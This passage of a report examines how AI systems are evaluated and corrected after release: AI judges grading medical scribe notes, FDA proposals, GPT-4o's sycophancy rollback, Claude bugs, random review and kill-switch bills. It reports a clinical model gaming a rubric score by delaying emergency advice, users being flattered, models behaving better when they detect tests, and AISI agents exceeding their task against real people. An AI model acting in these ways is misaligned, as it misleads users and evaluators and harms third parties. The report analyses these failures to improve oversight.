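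Asking the judge to check for completeness barely helped. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes that were missing a fact and 6.2% of complete notes, so it still missed most omissions. A judge built on another company's model also did somewhat better than the original eight, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete ones.

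This weakness matters because omissions are common. Fox and colleagues cite earlier audits by human reviewers in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of scribes' errors. The team's own commercial judge scored 52% on the pairs with a missing fact.

### What a reported error rate depends on

A judge's verdicts also depend on how strict its instructions are. In the audit of three scribes, Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 possible errors under two instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject every candidate it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction.

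Abou Mrad and colleagues cite this result as a reason to finalize a judge's instructions before testing it. The result means that a vendor's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what instructions the judge was given. The researchers deliberately replaced a strict standard with a lenient one, so the result doesn't show that a small change of wording would have such a large effect.

Neither standard is obviously correct. A physician on the research team, who didn't know which candidates the judges had confirmed, considered 20 of the 21 confirmed errors to be real. But the physician also considered all nine rejected candidates in the sample to be real, so the strict standard probably undercounts errors.

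The reported failure rate also depends on which model judges the notes. Under the strict instruction, one company's model found a failure in 27.8% of a sample of notes, and another company's model found one in 54.8%. A hospital that changed the model it uses as a judge could therefore see its reported failure rate nearly double even if the notes stayed the same.

### Ninety percent agreement and no unsafe notes caught

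Developers often report how frequently a judge agrees with clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues use a constructed example to show why this can mislead. Clinicians and a judge each decide whether 100 notes are safe. A note is safe if it kept an instruction about when to seek emergency care. The judge passes five unsafe notes and fails five safe ones.

| | Unsafe notes common | Unsafe notes rare |
|---|---|---|
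| Unsafe notes | 50 | 5 |
| Unsafe notes the judge catches | 45 | 0 |
| Safe notes | 50 | 95 |
| Safe notes the judge passes | 45 | 90 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |

Both columns have 90 correct verdicts out of 100, so agreement is 90% in each. When unsafe notes are rare, nearly all the correct verdicts are for safe notes. As with the Moscow mammograms, passing everything would give higher agreement, here 95%.

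*Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would show the problem in this case. Zero means agreement no better than chance, and kappa is 0.80 in the first column and −0.05 in the second. But a hospital still needs to know how many notes were unsafe and how many of those the judge missed.

### How a judge changes the system it grades

A judge that only reports scores has no effect on the notes. Once a team uses those scores to choose a prompt (the instructions given to the scribe) or to train the model, the judge becomes part of the intervention it was supposed to measure. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a scribe that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and a judge whose rubric doesn't cover follow-up instructions. With some invented numbers, the process could go like this:

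1. The judge passes notes that lack the advice, and they enter patients' records.
2. The team compares two prompts on 100 notes each. With prompt A, the scribe invents a detail in 10 notes and omits the advice in 5. With prompt B, it invents a detail in 4 and omits the advice in 15. No note has both errors.
3. The judge catches every invented detail but no missing advice. It passes 90 notes under prompt A and 96 under prompt B, so the team chooses B. The true number of flawed notes has risen from 15 to 19.
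4. The team trains the next model on notes that the judge passed, including the 15 without the advice. The model may learn to leave the advice out more often.
5. The same judge grades the new model and reports another improvement.

The result resembles the contaminated labels in the earlier simulations, but here the error can spread even if no clinician is swayed. The team doesn't have to retrain anything either, because trying many prompts and keeping the one with the highest score has a similar effect.

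When a low score prompts a clinician to read the notes and decide what to fix, the clinician can catch problems the judge missed. But if the judge also selects which notes the clinician reads, its blind spots still affect what gets fixed.

There is some experimental evidence that this happens. In one study cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, researchers trained a medical consultation model on a score that added up the items in a rubric. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than those of the model without this training, judged by physician-written criteria that the researchers had kept out of training.

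In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from a different model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

These studies don't show that training on a judge's scores always makes a clinical model worse, and the training study didn't measure harm to patients. Other teams have reported better benchmark results from judge-trained models. None of the studies cited in the perspective prospectively compared judges' labels with clinicians' labels using an independent clinical measure, so nobody knows how much is lost when judges replace clinicians.

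### Safeguards and their cost

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose testing the judge and any change based on its scores separately. To test the judge, the team first locks its model, instructions and rubric. Several clinicians then grade the same notes without seeing the judge's scores or one another's. The team reports the judge's misses and false alarms for each criterion and compares them with limits set in advance. After release, clinicians also review a random sample of the notes that the judge passed.

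To test a change, the team compares the new version with the old one on cases not used in development. The assessors must be independent of the people who built the judge or chose the new version, and they don't know which version wrote each note. If the team uses the results to make further revisions, it needs fresh cases for the next test or strict limits on how much it may learn from each round.

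The perspective doesn't estimate the cost, but clinicians' time would probably be the largest part. If 5% of notes are unsafe, a hospital that wants 50 unsafe notes to measure the judge's sensitivity needs about 1,000 randomly chosen notes. If three clinicians each spend ten minutes on every note, the review takes 500 hours in total. Even then, a judge that catches 45 of the 50 unsafe notes could have a true sensitivity from about 79% to 96%. Adding notes already known to be unsafe would save time, but they may be easier or harder to judge than unsafe notes found in practice.

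If the supplier updates the judge's model, the hospital can run the new judge on the same 1,000 graded notes at little cost and see whether the verdicts have changed. Clinicians still have to grade some recent notes, because patients and consultations change too.

Adding AI judges costs less than paying more clinicians, but it is a poor substitute. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when it judged its own answers and near the bottom when other companies' models judged them. Using judges from several companies reduces this bias but doesn't remove errors that all the judges share. In the study, pooling judges made the scores more consistent but no closer to clinicians' views.

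Clinicians don't always agree with one another either. In an audit of 124 urology consultations that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three urologists showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The team can settle on one answer to a question like whether the note kept the emergency advice, but for a question like whether the note is complete enough, it can only check that the judge's answer falls within the range of reasonable opinions.

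The perspective's strictest proposals are for high-risk uses. A model trained on a judge's scores would remain experimental until an independent study of its use in care supported it. A developer who claims that a judge's labels are as good as clinicians' would also have to train a second, otherwise identical model on clinicians' labels and compare the two. That could be very expensive, and a hospital can't do it for a model it has bought. For a small change that is easy to reverse, a blinded comparison on stored cases followed by a monitored release would be enough.

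Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their requirements are feasible. If the full set is too expensive, hospitals might stop checking notes, which would be worse than using an imperfect AI judge. A cheaper compromise is to have the judge flag suspicious notes, while clinicians decide what to repair and also read a random sample of notes. Current practice falls well short of the full proposal. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no human experts check the judge, and the others used a median of three experts.

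### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

The law firm Arnold & Porter summarises the ideas in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Before release, the FDA might assess a product somewhat as medicine assesses a doctor, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by checks on real or simulated patients. After release, there are three main options for monitoring:

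- The manufacturer repeats the original tests at intervals.
- Clinicians review a sample of the product's real outputs.
- The manufacturer monitors for drift or declining performance.

The FDA asks how manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and professional bodies should divide this work. It also asks how manufacturers should detect updates to models they get from other companies. Depending on the change, a manufacturer might only have to record it, or might need permission first. A predetermined change control plan could cover some expected changes. Model suppliers could also give the FDA confidential information about their models, and manufacturers could refer to it in their own applications.

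The FDA is also open to AI judges. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the agency asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and that it would expect an AI that grades test answers to be as independent as a human expert. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that the FDA's paper doesn't specify what evidence a manufacturer needs when an AI judge has selected the change. They propose that the manufacturer document an independent clinical evaluation.

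The most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly supports this and said it would file a comment. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also says that premarket studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics's clients would benefit from the change, but its argument about unpredictable failures is good, especially for a product that accepts any question.

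Lenz (2026), a regulatory expert, doubts in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA will make this exchange. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them. Some of the monitoring might also need new legal powers. Under the current quality rules, a design change after release triggers new testing, but a generative product can drift without a distinct design change.

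The American Hospital Association told the FDA in earlier comments that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", 24x7 Magazine reports. If the FDA relaxed its pre-release requirements and left hospitals to do the monitoring, the cost would move from manufacturers to hospitals, many of which have little staff time for the work.

Easing earlier testing requirements in exchange for monitoring is reasonable only if the monitoring works, and patients bear the risk until it detects a problem. A manufacturer that relied on an AI judge could easily miss omissions, which make up much of AI scribes' errors. To reduce this risk, the FDA could require the manufacturer to plant known errors, including missing facts, in test outputs and show that its monitoring catches them before the agency eases any requirements.

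Even a strict version of these rules might not apply to scribes, because the FDA regulates medical devices and Dai and colleagues note that it is unclear whether scribes count as devices. If a scribe doesn't count as one, the hospital would have to put any monitoring requirements into its contract with the vendor, including notice of changes to the underlying model.

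## Which practices carry over to general AI systems

Developers of general AI systems also have to correct faults after release. These systems include assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer almost any question, and agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and testing a program. How much their developers can borrow from medicine depends on whether the conditions that help hospitals correct diagnostic AI also hold for these products.

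### The conditions that help in medicine

Six conditions help people correct diagnostic AI, even if medicine meets them imperfectly. The AI has a defined task. A later biopsy or another scan often shows whether it was right. The user is trained and can form an independent view. The hospital can find out which version it is running. A manufacturer is legally responsible for the product, and a regulator can take it off the market.

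General assistants fail the first condition almost by definition. A test of a bleed detector only has to cover one question, but even the purely medical questions put to Stanford's ChatEHR were too varied to cover with a test prepared in advance. An agent's task is often better defined. A coding agent, for example, has to produce a program that works.

People can also find out sooner whether a coding agent was right than whether a diagnostic AI was, because a broken program usually fails when someone runs it, though a security hole might go unnoticed for years. There is no test like a biopsy for checking advice about whether to quit a job. If the advice turns out badly, the user may not blame the assistant, and the developer will probably never hear about it.

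Users also differ in how well they can judge the output. A radiologist can read the scan without the AI, and a programmer can read an agent's code. But people often ask an assistant about a rash or a contract because they can't judge it themselves. They are less equipped to spot an error than the inexperienced radiologists who mostly went along with wrong suggestions on mammograms.

A version is harder to define for a general AI system. An assistant's behaviour depends on the model, the *system prompt* (instructions that the developer adds to every conversation), settings such as how long the model reasons, and the servers that run it. The developer can change any of these without changing the product's name. Changes also come quickly. In April 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in ten days.

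General assistants also have no equivalent of the reporting duties and recall procedure in US device law, and responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a product on another's model. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can return every user to an earlier version at once, which no device manufacturer can do for hospitals that install their own updates. This doesn't work for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

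### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

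User ratings contributed to the fault. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

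Each change had looked beneficial separately, but two changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. In an invented example, a user describes a poor business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight given to user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
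| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If one change moves 20% of the weight to user ratings, training still favours the frank answer, but a second change of the same size makes it favour flattery. Combined effects like this are why the FDA asks manufacturers to assess the changes in a plan together.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

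Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had this written requirement but didn't test for sycophancy before release.

The repair was much faster than most in medicine. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday was sure something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, while Michigan's hospital took three years to replace its sepsis model.

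### Faults that Claude's users noticed first

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. The company traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Misconfigured servers corrupted some outputs. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, affected another model for almost two weeks.

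Anthropic admitted that its tests had missed the problems users were reporting, in a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company says the longest-running bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September and thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the faults.

The reports of Anthropic's bugs were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. The Mayo Clinic had the same difficulty with its artery algorithm. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary, adds that Anthropic had no clear way to connect the reports with its recent changes.

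It happened again in 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, the company traced a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
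| A system prompt limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first its staff could not reproduce the problems through their own use or testing. The bug in the second change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. After users complained, the company still needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

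LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for leaving users uninformed for seven weeks while many assumed that they were at fault. The criticism is a little unfair about the first change, which Anthropic had announced inside the product, but users had no comparable warning about the bug.

These are developers' own accounts of faults that drew many complaints, so they can't show how often faults go unnoticed. The faults were also changes for the worse, which regular users are well placed to notice. A programmer who uses an agent every day can tell that it has become forgetful. Users would be much less likely to complain about a fault that had been there since the first release, or one they enjoyed.

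### Limits fixed before a change

A medical device manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can't relax a limit after seeing the results, though few devices have such a plan. OpenAI had more freedom with GPT-4o, and weighed good user ratings against some testers' unease only after it had seen both. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the user tests look good. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might make the agent less intelligent.

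Fixed limits cover only the failures someone thought to measure, and an assistant can fail in far more ways than a bleed detector. OpenAI could have met every limit it had and still released the sycophantic model. Fixed limits still help stop a known fault from coming back, and OpenAI has said it is adding sycophancy to its release tests. Wider testing also helps. Anthropic's prompt limiting the length of answers passed weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

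Frequent updates are less of an obstacle when a computer can mark the answers. Suppose a coding agent solves 70% of its test tasks and a change reduces this to 67%. The developer needs about 3,000 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A large developer can run that many automatically before a release. A diagnostic AI takes far longer to check because experts have to read the scans. Candour and tact are also harder to test because they need human testers or an AI judge, and a developer in a hurry may be tempted to skip the human testers.

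The developer of a general AI system can waive limits it set for itself, whereas a medical device manufacturer generally breaks the law if it departs from its authorised plan.

### Tests on the user's own work

The Danish hospital needed a local audit to discover its bleed detector's low specificity. A company that uses a general model for a fixed job can run a similar check. For instance, an insurer that uses a model to sort claims could keep 500 old claims with known answers and rerun them whenever the model changes. Stanford already does this for ChatEHR's automated tasks.

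Most people who use an assistant can't test it this way. They have no set of questions with known answers, and their next question may be unlike any they have asked before. Local testing is a good practice for organisations with defined tasks, but everyone else has to rely on the developer or an outside evaluator. Similarly, the AI Now Institute (2024) argues that FDA-style checks transfer most directly to specific applications, where testing safety and effectiveness is most practical, and much less easily to the underlying models.

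Testers need to test the product that people use. In 2026 some of Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Code meant for trying out new features, and the company now wants more of them to use the exact public version. Customers also need to know when to repeat their tests. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it has since promised to announce even subtle changes.

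### Incident reports

The FDA receives few reports about most diagnostic AI, but clinicians' comments have helped hospitals fix sudden, visible faults. User reports have also helped AI developers. Anthropic credits the 2026 repairs to people who used Claude Code's feedback command or posted reproducible examples online.

Governments have concentrated on more dangerous incidents. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The FRONTIER Act, a bill for a national system, also included incident reporting as introduced in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Neither is likely to bring in many reports of ordinary wrong answers.

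People who can't judge an answer can't report that it is wrong, so complaints will mostly be about what annoys them. Few users would complain that an assistant had praised them too much, so a developer should never treat the number of complaints as an error rate. But unlike the FDA, the developer knows how often people used each version. If complaints about forgetfulness rise from 40 to 120 per million conversations after an update, the developer has a good reason to investigate that day, even if most of the affected users said nothing.

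This works only if each report records the model, system prompt, settings and server, much as MedLog does for medical AI. Developers could also share information with users sooner. LeadDev argues that a detailed explanation weeks later does not replace a warning during the incident. A short public notice that the company is investigating would take little effort, though it might attract complaints about unrelated problems.

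### Random review of accepted answers

Re-reading a random sample of cases finds errors that the AI and the clinician both made. The same practice would suit general AI assistants, because a user who accepts a wrong answer gives the developer no sign of the error and may even give the answer a thumbs-up. Neither OpenAI's account of GPT-4o nor Anthropic's account of Claude Code lists random review of accepted answers among its planned improvements.

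Such a review would take surprisingly little work, because the sample size needed for a given precision hardly depends on the number of users. If experts read 1,000 random conversations and find harmful flattery in 20, the true share is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%, whether the assistant has a million users or 500 million. At five minutes per conversation, the reading would take about 83 hours. The experts would disagree about some conversations, but they could still compare the rate before and after an update.

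Privacy is a more serious objection than cost. People tell assistants things they would not want a stranger to read, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations when the company investigated the 2025 faults. A developer could ask randomly selected users for permission and remove names before anyone reads the text. Those who agree will differ from those who refuse, so the sample would be less representative than a hospital's audit. It would still include people who had no complaint, whom feedback buttons largely miss. Businesses could more easily review a sample of their own staff's work.

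Agents are harder to review because a single task may involve hundreds of steps. It is now common to use a language model to monitor an agent's actions, but the monitor can miss certain kinds of problems, as AI judges do with missing facts. People would still need to check some of the tasks it passed.

### Tests kept outside the training loop

The simulations of retraining and the studies of AI judges both suggest that a system can learn the errors of whatever grades it. The GPT-4o update is an example from outside medicine. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train the model, and used the same kind of clicks as one measure when it tested the model on users before release. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well on that test. The expert testers, whose judgement was less exposed to this problem, did have doubts about the model.

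AI developers can keep some tests away from their training teams, as the FDA asks device manufacturers to do, or have an outside evaluator run those tests. The White House has begun to require something similar. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

A secret test may still fail if the model can tell that it is being tested. A bleed detector can learn to recognise a hospital from its scans, but it cannot detect that it is being evaluated. A capable language model can sometimes infer this from an artificial scenario, and may behave better there than in ordinary use. This is probably the largest difference from medicine, because it weakens every practice that relies on testing before release.

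Evaluators can reduce the problem by building tests from real requests, which look like ordinary use, and by comparing the results with a random sample of what the model does after release. A large gap between the two would be a warning. But observation in use also has limits. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

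### A named person who can suspend the system

The Michigan hospital had a committee that could switch off its sepsis alerts, but guidance for hospitals doesn't always specify who has that power. For AI developers, suspending a system can be technically easy, as OpenAI's rollback showed, but it is less clear who may order a suspension over the objections of the team that wanted the release.

AISI provides a recent example of a full suspension. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was then able to resume most of its evaluations. AISI had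 no paying customers waiting for these tests, so a company might find such a pause harder.

In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). A switch is useful only if someone has the authority to use it and knows when to use it.

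The main argument against giving one person this power is that a mistaken shutdown could hurt many people. Hospitals and businesses may depend on the same model, and a stopped agent could leave a task half finished. To limit this risk, the person on duty could be allowed to restore the previous version for a day or two, but need a second signature for a full shutdown. Restoring the previous version was enough for GPT-4o. The choice is much harder if the earlier version has the same fault or the model is open-weight.

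### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Some people want to apply medicine's legal regime to general AI, as well as its practices. The idea became prominent in 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, suggested at a congressional hearing that large-scale AI should have an FDA-like regime. That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* set out a detailed version for *foundation models*, general models like GPT-4 that other companies build on. The report drew on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review.

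The institute argued that these models were at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of devices, and more novel, and that their risks could be just as severe. It proposed an approval gate before release, at which the developer would have to demonstrate safety and undergo outside audits. Its other recommendations covered much of the correction loop:

- Developers would document the changes they planned or could foresee, somewhat as in a predetermined change control plan.
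- Users would have an easy way to report serious risks, and companies would disclose incidents, including near misses.
- Developers, the companies that deploy their models and the sites that host them would have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that turned out to be harmful.

Three years later, Congress has three main bills to consider, which Hashim and colleagues compare. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

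| Bill | Who tests the models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards |

The MONITOR Act is closest to the FDA's system, and Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would help with one of the conditions general AI lacks. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

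Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government could not have blocked the sycophantic GPT-4o under this draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft favours the company's business interests and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model.

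Britain is relying on cooperation for now. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee advanced models. It says it doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers, and hopes to work out good practice with them that could later inform formal standards.

### Delay and the protection of large companies

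Critics of requiring approval before release expect it to delay useful products and protect the companies that can afford it. Libertarian groups and writers opposed licensing for these reasons soon after the first proposals in 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute also accepted that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and benefit large companies, and that a regulator might rely too heavily on the industry for expertise.

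The concern about delay is strongest for updates. Anthropic withdrew its faulty system prompt after four days. If a regulator had needed 30 days to approve the withdrawal, users would have had worse code for another month. A sensible law would let developers return to an approved version without seeking approval again. It could also allow change control plans for routine updates. Without such a provision, a regulator could not keep up with a product that goes through fifteen version numbers in ten days.

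Lighter duties for small developers would reduce the advantage to large ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested this for companies with fewer users, and the original FRONTIER Act based its requirements on a developer's size. But a small company could release a dangerous model, so a regulator would also need to consider what the model can do.

Supporters of approval, such as the AI Now Institute, argue that review before release puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, while enforcement afterwards often comes too late to repair the harm. This is a good argument for reviewing dangerous capabilities, but medicine's experience suggests that approval has limits. FDA clearance did not prevent the Danish bleed detector's false alarms, and an assistant with millions of different uses would probably have more problems that its regulator did not foresee.

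The choice between approval before release and rollback afterwards should therefore depend heavily on how easily someone can undo the harm. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, restoring the old version a week later would help little, so the case for approval before release is strong even if it causes delay. For a forgetful coding agent, approval would add little to a quick rollback. Sycophancy falls in between, because a few days of flattery did most users no harm, but someone in a crisis could have acted on it.
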